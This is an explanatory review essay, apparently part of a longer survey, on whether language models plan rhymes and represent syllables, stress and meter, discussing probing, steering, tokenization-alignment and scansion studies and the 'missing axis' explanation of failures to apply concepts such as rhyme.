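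The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like", which sets up the simile. After a first line ending in "light", adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." This line makes sense but doesn't rhyme, so any comparison the model makes between the two endings was too weak to change the planned word. In another poem, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature evidently represents the word's meaning as well as the word itself.

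This is good evidence that the model sometimes plans, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model didn't plan in the others or because their replacement model missed the features. They also say their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes.

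### Rhyme planning in other models

Later studies found that most open models don't rely on the line break in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". While the model continued one line of a pair, they replaced its hidden states at one position, in all layers at once, with those from the other line. They then counted how often the model's new line rhymed with the other line's last word.

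| Model | Replacing the last word of the first line | Replacing the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models, only Gemma 3 27B used information stored at the line break. Each figure comes from 100 completions of five pairs of lines, but the differences are too large for the small number of pairs to matter much.

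Linear probes, however, predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next word in the largest model of each family. Qwen and Llama also had the information at the line break, but replacing it changed almost nothing. This is possible because attention keeps the last word of the first line available throughout the second, so a model can look back at it when predicting the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's "near the end" features in Qwen3 work this way.

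In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads. Passing the other rhyme through these heads alone changed 57% of the lines, compared with 63% for replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer. *What's the plan?* used a different method and found a pronounced effect from steering at the line break only in this model and Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, two heads read the rhyme from the end of the first line. In four couplets, changing only these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the model's next word.

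The studies disagree about whether the smaller models plan. *What's the plan?* concludes that even models with one billion parameters do, because steering the last word of the first line changes the rhyme in all of them. But an improvising model would respond the same way, because it would attend to the altered word and produce a rhyme for it.

The words in the middle of the line are better evidence. The researchers hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and had the model complete it. All the models chose a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line helped set up the rhyme. Steering also changed these earlier words. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B from "-ing" to "-ight", "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

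Hanna and Ameisen found little such planning in Qwen3. They took lines the model had written with and without steering towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of each, and had the model complete them all with the steering on. It reached the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines led up to that rhyme no better than the unsteered ones. This test may miss weak planning, because the steering itself pushes the model towards the new rhyme and can mask any help from the earlier words. The larger Qwen models did occasionally plan a short phrase. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night".

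The clearest negative result comes from Jacopin, who tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for "around" at the line break made a Gemma model start its next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases, as in "Around the town, she went about." The intervention was strong enough to affect the model, but it didn't redirect the rhyme. The number of lines with the original rhyme fell only from 220 to 188. Lines rhyming with "around" increased from 21 to 38, but all 38 contained "around" itself, and the number without the word fell from 17 to zero.

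Jacopin selected the features for promoting a word immediately, not for representing a plan, so they might have been the wrong ones. A further experiment used no features and instead copied the entire hidden state at the line break, at every layer, from one poem to another that differed only in the last word of the third line. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the change. The hidden states at the line break differed between the poems, so they contained some information about the last word, but the Gemma model hardly used it to choose the rhyme. The experiment could have detected an effect in as few as about 1.4% of lines, so it rules out anything like the 70% in Claude 3.5 Haiku for this model. It can't show how large a model has to be to plan at the line break.

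## Syllables, stress and meter

The couplet experiments by Ma and Rui and others measured only whether the last word of a line rhymed, but meter involves every syllable. Some kinds of verse have a set number of syllables and others a set number of stresses, but modern English verse has both, as Kenyon Review's *Poetry for People Who Hate Poetry* (2019) explains. To keep to a meter, a model would have to represent the number of syllables so far, the stress on each one, and the pattern they should fit.

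Scanning a line means marking its syllables, stresses and meter. In *TrochAIc*, Glaser (2025) used a computer program to scan more than 100,000 lines of eighteenth-century iambic pentameter, including "What fully to describe is past my Art".

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable | What | ful- | ly | to | de- | scribe | is | past | my | Art |
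| Meter | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak | strong |
| Stressed? | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The line has only four stresses for five strong positions, but the program still gives it the standard pattern.

### Which parts could have a direction

The syllable count is a quantity, so a direction could represent it if each extra syllable moved the hidden state the same distance along that direction. This seems plausible for single words. For a whole line, the model has to keep a running total, and the closest known mechanisms represent counts along curves. Gurnee and colleagues studied one that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) reports the same geometry in another, which helps a model end a sentence at a given length. Neither study was about syllables.

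The network has one vector per token, not one per syllable, so a single direction can't always represent stress, even though stress has only two values in Glaser's notation. If "describe" is a single token, its vector has to represent an unstressed syllable followed by a stressed one, and a single direction for "stressed" wouldn't show which syllable is stressed. The model would need separate directions for "first syllable stressed" and "second syllable stressed", or one for each common stress pattern.

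Iambic meter alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, so the model has to represent whether the next syllable is in an odd or an even position. A cutoff on the syllable count can't separate the two, because odd and even numbers alternate along the line. A separate direction could represent the difference, with a value of 1 after an odd number of syllables and −1 after an even number. Like the days of the week, a meter with a beat on every third syllable would fit more naturally on a circle, with its three positions 120° apart.

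The model also has to compare the stresses with the pattern. Let *s* be 1 for a stressed syllable and 0 for an unstressed one, and let *w* be 1 for a weak position and 0 for a strong one. Only a stressed syllable in a weak position makes *s* + *w* greater than 1.5, so one direction with a cutoff can detect it. Detecting whether stress and position agree is harder, because no straight line separates agreement from disagreement, just as none separated black pieces from white ones in Othello. A network would have to compute agreement with a non-linear step before it could represent it as a direction.

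Whether a whole line is iambic pentameter depends on all of these comparisons together. Smith and Anttila, in *Metrical Tension and Prose Cadence*, choose between possible scansions by counting the rules each one breaks. Scanned as iambic pentameter, "When forty winters shall besiege thy brow" breaks none of their five rules. If the pattern starts with a strong position instead, all five stresses fall in weak positions and all five strong positions hold unstressed syllables.

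Meter is more ambiguous in some other traditions. *A Lattice-Based HMM Approach to Aruz Scansion of Ottoman Poetry* (2026) distinguishes fourteen meters and notes that a single line often fits more than one. A model might therefore need several lines before its hidden states could indicate the meter.

### Probing six models for sound

The most detailed evidence on syllable counts comes from Liao and Shi, who trained linear probes on six text-only models. They gave each model a word or a pair of words and took the hidden state at the last token, at six depths from the embedding layer to the final layer. There were three tasks:

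- **Rhyme:** Tell 200 rhyming pairs from 200 other pairs. The rhyming pairs had to differ in their last three letters, which excluded pairs such as "procrastination" and "verification".
- **Pronunciation:** Predict the speech sounds of 2,000 common words.
- **Syllable count:** Predict the number of syllables in the same words.

They trained each probe on 80% of the examples, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the score at each model's best layer. For pronunciation and syllables, the score is *R*², where zero means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

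| Model | Rhyme | Rhyme, letters separated | Pronunciation (*R*²) | Syllable count (*R*²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.0% | 79.5% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | 66.2% | 79.1% | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 72.4% | 83.9% | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% | 82.7% | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.7% | 85.4% | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 85.1% | 0.39 | 0.71 |

With ordinary text, the best layer was between 20% and 60% of the way through the network in every case except BERT's rhyme score, which peaked 80% of the way through. Probes did no better than chance on random vectors, or on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 when Liao and Shi replaced the correct labels with random ones.

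The rhyme scores overstate how well the probes detect rhyme. At the embedding layer, attention has not yet moved any information between words, so the last token's vector contains nothing about the first word. A probe there should not be able to detect whether the two words rhyme, but it was right 72.5% of the time for Llama 3.1 and 71.4% for Llama 3. The second words in the rhyming pairs must have differed from those in the other pairs in some way that the controls couldn't detect. Only the further rise to about 80% in later layers could come from comparing the two words.

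The low pronunciation scores probably have more to do with the method than with the models. Liao and Shi numbered the 39 English speech sounds and used a regression to predict the numbers. The order is arbitrary, but a regression treats sound 10 as halfway between sounds 9 and 11. Liao and Shi acknowledge that this format is unnatural but say they chose it to keep the probe simple. The phoneme probe of McLaughlin and colleagues, which had a separate output for each sound, did far better on a smaller Llama model.

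For the column with separated letters, Liao and Shi inserted slashes, so that "boy" became "b/o/y" and the model received each letter as its own token. This improved the best rhyme score for all six models. Commas and dots worked about as well in the four models tested with them. ByT5, which always reads text in units smaller than a word, has only 580 million parameters but scored 81%, about the same as the 7B and 8B models on ordinary text.

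These results suggest that tokens hide information about sound that the models could otherwise use, but length may explain part of the scores. BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-neo add a token's position to its embedding, so with separated letters the last token's vector also reveals how many letters the pair has. At the embedding layer, the probes on these models were already right 69% to 73% of the time, probably because the rhyming pairs tended to differ in length from the others. The Llama models' 85% is still higher, but it should be compared with about 70% rather than 50%.

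When Liao and Shi asked models outright whether two words rhymed, separating the letters didn't reliably help.

### When tokens don't match syllables

A word's syllables and its tokens are two ways of cutting up the same letters. Liao and Shi measure how far they differ with the syllabification–tokenization alignment distance, or STAD. A word with *n* + 1 letters has *n* gaps between letters. For each gap, write 1 if there is a break and 0 if there isn't, once for the syllables and once for the tokens. Then

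STAD = number of gaps where the two differ / *n*.

"Musical" has the syllables "mu-si-cal", but the Llama 3 tokenizer splits it into "mus" and "ical".

| Gap after | m | mu | mus | musi | music | musica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllable break | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token break | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Different? | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

Three of the six gaps differ, so the STAD is 0.5. A tokenizer that kept "musical" whole would do better, at 2/6 = 0.33, but would still miss both syllable breaks.

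For each model, Liao and Shi drew 1,000 words with a STAD of zero and 1,000 with a STAD above 0.25, then trained separate probes on the two groups to count the syllables in each word. These are the best *R*² scores.

| Model | Matched words (STAD = 0) | Mismatched words (STAD > 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
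| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.79 |

Liao and Shi conclude that models represent the rhythm of words better when tokens and syllables line up. There is a simpler explanation for much of the gap. If the STAD is zero, every token is exactly one syllable, so the number of syllables equals the number of tokens. A probe can then succeed by reading how many tokens the word has, without any information about sound. BERT's nearly perfect score came from the embedding layer, where the vector reveals the last token's position but nothing about how the word sounds as a whole. GPT-neo also scored 0.945 there. (GPT-2 adds positions too, but its probe failed at that layer for no obvious reason.)

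The scores for mismatched words are better evidence that the models represent syllable counts, because counting tokens no longer gives the answer. But longer words tend to have more syllables, and Gurnee and colleagues found that token embeddings contain information about length in characters. A stricter test would use words like "strength", with eight letters and one syllable, and "idea", with four letters and three syllables.

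The pronunciation probes also did somewhat better on matched words in four of the six models. In Llama 3.1, for example, the best score was 0.39 for matched words and 0.35 for mismatched ones.

Liao and Shi suspect that many mismatches come from cognates, words with related forms in other languages. "Musical" has cognates such as the Czech "muzikál" and the Finnish "musikaali", and the varied spellings may lead a tokenizer to break the word in odd places. Mismatched words did have more cognates in CogNet, a cognate database, but this is only a correlation.

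### Training on phonetic transcriptions

Replacing the tokenizer of a finished model is hard, so Liao and Shi tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B about sound by fine-tuning it on 4,200 examples. In 3,000 of them, an ordinary question had up to two words marked, and the answer began with a phonetic transcription of those words. The other 1,200 showed how to use transcriptions to judge rhymes, count syllables and list a word's sounds. For example, answers to syllable questions included the word's transcription and a count of the vowels in it.

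The fine-tuned model did better on all three tasks when tested on words that were not in its training examples. Its scores on two general benchmarks fell by about one point, from 69.9% to 68.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 65.3% to 64.4% on MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects.

Models still counted syllables much better in matched words than in mismatched ones. The training taught the model a written procedure, and Liao and Shi tested its answers rather than its hidden states, so the improvement is not evidence of a new or clearer direction for sound.

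### Looking for stress inside a model

No one seems to have published probes for syllable stress or for the meter of a whole line in a text-only language model, at least for English and other European verse. No one seems to have tried steering a model along a direction for either one. This is the largest gap in the evidence on meter.

Stress is easier to study in models trained on audio. *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (2025) reports that classifiers could detect stress in Dutch, English, German, Polish and Hungarian from such a model's internal representations. In Polish and Hungarian, where stress has a fixed place in the word, the classifiers may have relied partly on where words begin and end.

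A probe on a text model would need different controls. Words like "record", whose stress differs between the noun and the verb, would make a poor test because a probe could get all of them right by reading the part of speech. Two-syllable verbs would be better because they vary in stress but not in part of speech. "Answer" and "enter" are stressed on the first syllable, and "begin" and "relax" on the second. To test for meter, researchers could compare the hidden states of a word like "to" in strong and weak positions, since the token is the same in both.

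The closest experiment on text models concerns emphasis on whole words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used audiobook recordings in which a program had rated each word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on its pitch, loudness and duration. A linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3.8 27B predicted the right label for 66.7% of words, compared with 62.9% at the embedding layer and 62.0% from giving each word its most common label.

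The probe therefore mostly detects which words people usually emphasize. To isolate the effect of context, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked at 948 words that readers emphasized in some places and not in others. On these words, the probe distinguished emphasized from unemphasized uses with an average score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The embedding layer scored 0.52. The hidden states contain some information about how context affects emphasis, but not a lot.

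Models may not be able to score much higher on the three labels from text alone, because two people reading the same passage agreed on only 63.8% of them. Model size made little difference, and a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 65.7%. Giving the models each sentence twice raised scores by about one point, because a model that processes text from left to right can use the end of the sentence only on the second pass. Such a model would have the same limit with meter when a word's stress depends on what follows it.

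Even this modest signal may not be about sound. Kakouros and O'Mahony (2023), in *What does BERT learn about prosody?*, found information about emphasis mostly in BERT's middle layers and took this as a sign that BERT relies on grammar and meaning. Models can infer emphasis from meaning. In *Knowing What to Stress* (2026), which tested sentences whose emphasis depends on the conversation, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right word 88.1% of the time and Qwen3 4B 57.5%. But a model can predict that a speaker would emphasize "describe" without representing which syllable of the word is stressed.

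Researchers could also mistake a feature that represents talk about poetry for one that represents meter. Neuronpedia, an online catalog of features found by sparse autoencoders, lists a feature in Llama 3.3 70B that makes the words "meter", "scheme" and "AABB" more likely. A model could use this feature in an essay about sonnets without tracking which syllables are stressed.

### Writing and labeling verse

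Without probes, the remaining evidence is what models can write and label, which is weaker because a model can produce the right output in many ways.

Models can pick up meter from examples alone. *Deep-speare* reports that a plain LSTM, an older type of network, learned the meter of sonnets without explicit instruction. Glaser fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 1,000 pairs of consecutive lines from Milton's *Paradise Lost*. The model kept to ten syllables and varied the position of its pauses, as Milton does. Without the fine-tuning, lines written from a prompt to imitate Milton tended to pause after the fourth syllable.

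Verse written by language models is often too regular. Three unstressed syllables in a row, like "-ly to de-" in the line at the start of this section, occur in 41% of the eighteenth-century lines but in only 5% of GPT-4o's unrhymed pentameter. This regularity could come from a model learning a rigid pattern of strong and weak positions, or from it reusing phrases that are common in metrical verse.

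Having a model label the stresses in a line is a more direct test. Glaser fine-tuned T5, a model that turns one text into another, on the scanned lines. The fine-tuned model reproduced the program's stress pattern exactly for 958 of 1,000 lines. On Shakespeare's Sonnet 129, its stress patterns needed an average of 0.7 corrections per line, compared with 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received one scanned sonnet as an example.

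Some of Claude's errors were in counting. It gave eleven marks for ten syllables in three of the fourteen lines, including "Is lust in action; and till action, lust". Glaser concludes that models like Claude lack information about the sound of verse, but one sonnet and one prompt can't establish this.

*Who Can Scan a Verse?* (Calegario and Valença) separates syllables from stress more systematically. It tests 24 models on dividing 500 lines of Portuguese verse into metrical syllables and marking the stresses. Portuguese vowels can merge across words, so "Teus formosos quinze anos" has eight ordinary syllables but only seven metrical ones. The best model, a version of GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on 7,040 lines, got 93.9% of the syllables right. The best model without fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.6 with three examples, got 74.1%.

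Marking stress was easier than finding the syllables. Claude Opus 4.6 marked stress correctly on 94.4% of the syllables it had divided correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 scanned only 7.4% of lines perfectly but scored 81.6% on stress. Most syllables are unstressed, however, including twelve of the eighteen in the study's two worked examples. A model that never marked a stress would score about 67% on those examples, close to the weakest models' scores in the study.

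A rule-based program supplied the correct answers in this study, so the scores measure agreement with its rules and notation. In a trial with ten lines, nine reasoning models failed to scan even one line exactly as the program did. Some ran out of space before finishing, and others put the stress marks in the wrong place relative to the syllable.

Fine-tuning may itself teach a model to scan, so a high score afterward doesn't show that the model learned meter in pretraining. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) tested this in *Stoicheia* on Ancient Greek, where meter depends on heavy and light syllables instead of stress. They pretrained a network on about 361 million words of Greek, then gave it and a copy with random weights the same fine-tuning to scan verse. The pretrained network scored 89.7% and the copy 87.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

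Pretraining helped more with vowel length, which Greek spelling often doesn't show. The score was 93.3% with pretraining and 87.3% without it. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland explain that a network can predict most syllable weights from the letters, but predicting the length of an ambiguous vowel requires knowledge of the word.

de la Rosa, Ros and González-Blanco (2020), in *Predicting metrical patterns in Spanish poetry with language models*, suggested that BERT models retain enough structural information to scan Spanish verse, because they did reasonably well after fine-tuning. The Greek result makes this inference doubtful unless a randomly initialized copy does clearly worse. Glaser's 96% for T5 has the same weakness, since he did not fine-tune an untrained copy for comparison.

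## Whether a missing axis explains failures to apply a concept

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly answered that the first line rhymes with the third, and the second with the fourth. They also asked it to fill the gap in a four-line poem with this scheme. The lines ended in "out", "frost", a gap and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", but the model wrote "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", the model answered that the words don't rhyme.

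The model may have learned the definition of rhyme but have no direction that separates rhymes from other pairs of words. If so, it would keep misapplying the concept, however well it could define it. The last answer is evidence against this explanation, because the model correctly rejected a pair that doesn't rhyme. But it could have answered "no" by default, so one example isn't enough to tell.

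### How often models fail

Mancoridis and colleagues asked when a test designed for people is also valid for language models. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 for texts that fit the concept and 0 for texts that don't. Let *f*₀ be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only by having interpretation *f*₀. If a model answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation *f* has *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*₀(*x*) for some other text *x*, then *x* is a "potemkin", named after the fake villages of legend.

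In the main experiment, the keystone was a definition. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then gave it three kinds of task:

- **Judging:** Decide whether an example fits the concept.
- **Writing:** Produce an example that also meets some extra conditions.
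- **Editing:** Change an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

The table shows the share of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models. Guessing would give 50% for judging.

| Field | Judging | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the failure rates for judging before publishing them, so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the models look worse than they are. The post halves all the published rates to compensate, but only the rates for judging had been doubled, so the models did fail about 40% of the writing and editing tasks overall.

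The post's other criticisms are stronger. One is that students can memorize a definition without being able to apply it, so a definition isn't a reliable keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with a simulation in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly to pass the keystone, but this improved its later performance only modestly. Another criticism is that the study has no human scores for comparison. The researchers show examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but some of the tasks look hard for anyone. One was to write a 3 × 3 game, with no number used twice, that had a specified number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without hurting the other.

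The study opens with an example about sound, but only four of its twelve literary concepts depend on sound (haiku, Shakespearean sonnet, slant rhyme and anapest), and each model wrote only one example per concept. Models did much worse at writing examples of game theory concepts, which don't involve sound. A missing axis for rhyme can't explain those failures, so either the models lack many different axes or something else often goes wrong when they apply a concept.

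In another experiment, nine models wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged their own texts in a separate query. Their judgments contradicted what they had set out to write 11% of the time. For literary concepts, the rate was 35% for GPT-4o and 2.5% for o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers. Even GPT-4o did better than the roughly 50% expected of a model that couldn't tell examples from non-examples at all, although its non-examples may have been easy to recognize for reasons unrelated to the concept.

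### Rhyme in Greek and German

In *LLMs Got Rhyme?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) asked eight models to classify rhymes in Modern Greek poetry, mainly by whether the stress falls on the last, second-to-last or third-to-last syllable. GPT-4o got 7.7% right at first and 50% right when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Claude 4.5 had the best score, 53.8%. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters got 23.1% right and did worse with step-by-step reasoning. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina conclude that the phonetic representations of Greek in these open models are "simply not there to reason over".

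This conclusion rests on the models' answers alone, and the scoring may not be reliable. The scoring program recorded "STRESS", "THE" and "SATURDAY" among the models' labels. It seems to have picked stray words out of the replies, so a model could lose points without misjudging any sounds. The percentages also correspond to 26 poems per condition, although the study describes a test set of 40.

The models did even worse at writing Greek poems with a particular type of rhyme. Three models wrote 26 poems each, and none had more than one poem that met all the requirements. But many of the rejected poems did rhyme. Asked for a rhyme with the stress on the third-to-last syllable, GPT-4o paired *anavióni* with *aplóni*, which rhyme but have the stress on the second-to-last syllable. Claude 4.5 made a more basic mistake when it paired *agapó* with *kséro*, which both end in "o" but don't rhyme because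 the stress falls on different syllables.

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina then had a program check each poem and report the errors to the model, which had up to 15 attempts. Claude 3.7's success rate rose from 3.8% to 73.1%. Repeated attempts alone could explain much of this gain, so it may not show that the model could rhyme correctly once told its mistakes. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance of success, 1 − 0.916¹⁵ ≈ 73% of the poems would succeed within 15 attempts even if the model ignored the feedback. With only 26 poems, a rate of 8.4% is hard to distinguish from the original 3.8%.

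How much a model's translation rhymes depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Klumpp (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Rhyme and Metre in LLM-generated Translations of Poetry*, had five models translate Shakespeare's 154 sonnets into German. A program identified the rhyming pairs of lines in each translation and compared them with the seven pairs in a typical Shakespearean sonnet. The score combines the share of those seven pairs that the translation contains with the share of the translation's rhyming pairs that are among the seven. A translation with five of the seven pairs and one other pair scores 2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 2 + 1) = 0.77.

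| Translator | Plain request | Asked to keep the meaning | Asked to keep rhyme and meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| o4-mini | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.72 |

Five published human translations scored between 0.89 and 0.96. When Klumpp asked GPT-5 to keep the meaning, it scored 0.01, the same as the translation program DeepL. Changing one sentence in the prompt raised GPT-5's score to 0.72. A model that can rhyme may therefore score low because of how it was prompted.

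Even the 0.72 may understate how well GPT-5 matches sounds, because Klumpp doesn't count identical rhymes, in which the consonant before the stressed vowel also matches, as in "leave" and "believe". When the prompt asked for rhyme and meter, about two thirds of GPT-5's translations contained at least two such pairs. Identical rhymes are harder to find than ordinary ones, and German poets usually avoid them, so Klumpp suspects the model's goal shifted during its reasoning. But a model can also produce an identical rhyme by repeating a word, so these pairs are only weak evidence of how well it matches sounds.

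Rhyme also conflicts with other requirements. Klumpp twice returned GPT-4o's translation to it and asked it to improve the form. The translations' rhyme score rose to 0.79, and their meter became as regular as that of the best human translators. But translations that kept closer to the form often contained ungrammatical phrases and nonsensical lines.

The newest models in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, so the scores don't measure how well models rhyme in late 2026, but they still help test explanations for the failures.

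### The argument for a missing axis

The missing-axis explanation amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. To apply a concept, a model has to tell its cases apart from other cases.
2. A network can tell cases apart only along a direction.
3. In the models that fail, this direction is absent.

If all three are true, the models should fail systematically, whatever definition they can recite.

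A weaker version of the argument is sound. If two inputs produce identical vectors at every position in some layer, the later layers must respond to both in the same way. A model that represented "night, kite" and "night, moon" identically would give the same answer for both, and one answer would be wrong. If this happened for every pair, the model would get half of a balanced test right. The model might instead base its answers on something that often goes with rhyme, such as spelling. It would then make predictable mistakes, such as accepting "cough" and "tough" as a rhyme and rejecting "night" and "kite".

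But a model doesn't always need to tell cases apart to apply a concept. As the section on rhyme explained, it can write a rhyme by carrying the ending "-ight" forward and making words with that ending more likely. It could also repeat pairs such as "moon" and "June" that often appear together in its training data. The first premise is therefore reasonable for judging unfamiliar pairs of words, but not for writing familiar rhymes.

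The second premise is false as stated. The Othello model could have told black pieces from white ones by multiplying two variables, without a direction for color. Other models store days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues also list a type of recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers, so distance from the center distinguishes positions rather than direction. To compare two rhyme endings, a model can use the inner product of two vectors, which no single direction in either word's space can replace.

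At the model's output, the second premise holds almost by definition. When a model answers a yes/no question, the log-odds of "yes" are the inner product of the final hidden state with *u*(yes) − *u*(no), just as they were for "queen" and "king". If the model always gives the correct answer a higher probability, the direction of this vector separates the rhymes from the other pairs. If the model often answers wrongly, that direction doesn't separate them properly, so saying that the axis is missing at the output only restates the failure. A missing axis can explain the failure only if it is missing earlier in the network, where the model needs it to work out the answer. This is one reason to specify the place in the model, as Lee and colleagues require.

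### Relations that are rare in the training data

There is evidence that a linear representation can be absent. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as country→capital. For each relation, they tried to find one linear map from the subject's hidden state *s* in a middle layer to the final hidden state *o* that produces the answer:

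*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

They estimated *W* from eight examples by measuring how *o* responded to small changes in *s*. They tested the map by using it to edit one subject's hidden state so that the model would give another subject's answer, for example, that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They call the share of successful edits the causality score.

Merullo and colleagues also counted how often the subjects and answers appeared together in about two trillion tokens of training text. In the model OLMo 7B, these counts had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality scores. Relations tended to score above 0.9 once their pairs had appeared together often enough:

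| Model | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

It didn't matter when in training a relation reached the threshold. Relations with enough co-occurrences early on were already likely to have a good linear map after 41 billion tokens.

These results make it plausible that a model has poor directions for concepts that were rare in its training data. But the study is correlational and covers only facts. Merullo and colleagues also say that linear representations of rare relations may exist but be harder to find with current methods. And *W* is a map between two sets of hidden states, so failing to find it doesn't mean that the model lacks a direction for a concept.

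The study also contains a counterexample to the claim that a missing linear representation leads to failure. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when the prompt contained five examples, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. The stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. The model answered most of the questions correctly without a single linear map that worked for all the stars, perhaps because it had learned many of the facts separately. Only one other relation, from products to their companies, had an accuracy far above its causality score.

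Models may likewise represent common words and rhymes reliably but not rare ones. In the Greek study, Claude 4.5 identified 65.6% of rhymes with the stress on the last syllable, but only 21.9% of those with the stress on the third-to-last. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina attribute the gap to the longer stretch between the stress and the end of the word, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. To separate the effects of length and frequency, researchers would have to compare rare and common words with the same stress pattern.

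### An axis can be weak

A direction can also be present to a degree, whereas the third premise allows only for presence or absence. If the components of rhymes and non-rhymes along the best direction are normally distributed with the same spread, and their averages are *D* standard deviations apart, the best cutoff classifies a share Φ(*D*/2) of the cases correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

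| Separation *D* | Highest accuracy along this direction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1.7 | 80% |
| 4 | 98% |

Liao and Shi's linear probes reached about 80% accuracy on English rhyme with ordinary text. A model that relied only on a direction this weak would misjudge about one pair in five, even if it used the direction perfectly.

A model can also fail often on whole poems even when it represents nearly all of the words well. A sonnet has seven rhyming pairs, so a model that got each pair right 92% of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven right in only 56% of sonnets (0.92⁷).

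Researchers can test whether a weak axis is enough to explain a model's mistakes by comparing the model's answers with a probe's on the same word pairs. If both are right 80% of the time and fail on the same pairs, a weak axis is a good explanation. If the probe is right 80% of the time and the model only 60%, something else must be going wrong as well. This comparison is limited because a better probe might find more information, and a probe can also use clues unrelated to rhyme.

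### Five rival explanations

A model can fail to apply a concept for at least five other reasons.

**The distinction is lost at the input.** The model may never have learned which letters or sounds a rare word's token represents. This can also cause an axis to be missing, in which case both explanations are true.

**The model stores the distinction non-linearly.** A linear probe then fails, although the later layers may be able to read the information.

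**The model stores the distinction but doesn't use it.** *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes failures of this kind in newer models. The researchers removed an essential part from correct definitions and asked models whether the result was still correct. While reasoning about one definition, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the missing part, that pages are loaded into memory "only when they are referenced", but still accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning rejected.

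**The concept overlaps with another one.** Interference from one can then produce a wrong reading of the other. "Soft" and "frost" have the same vowel in most accents and both end in "t", so the model may have produced "soft" because of interference from the poem's other rhyme, "frost" and "lost".

**Output habits override the concept.** The model may have the correct ending available but choose a word that is more common, fits the meaning better or matches its usual style. GPT-4o's "soft" is also consistent with this explanation, because the word suits a poem about a lonely cat in winter.

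The explanations lead to different predictions for the methods described in earlier sections.

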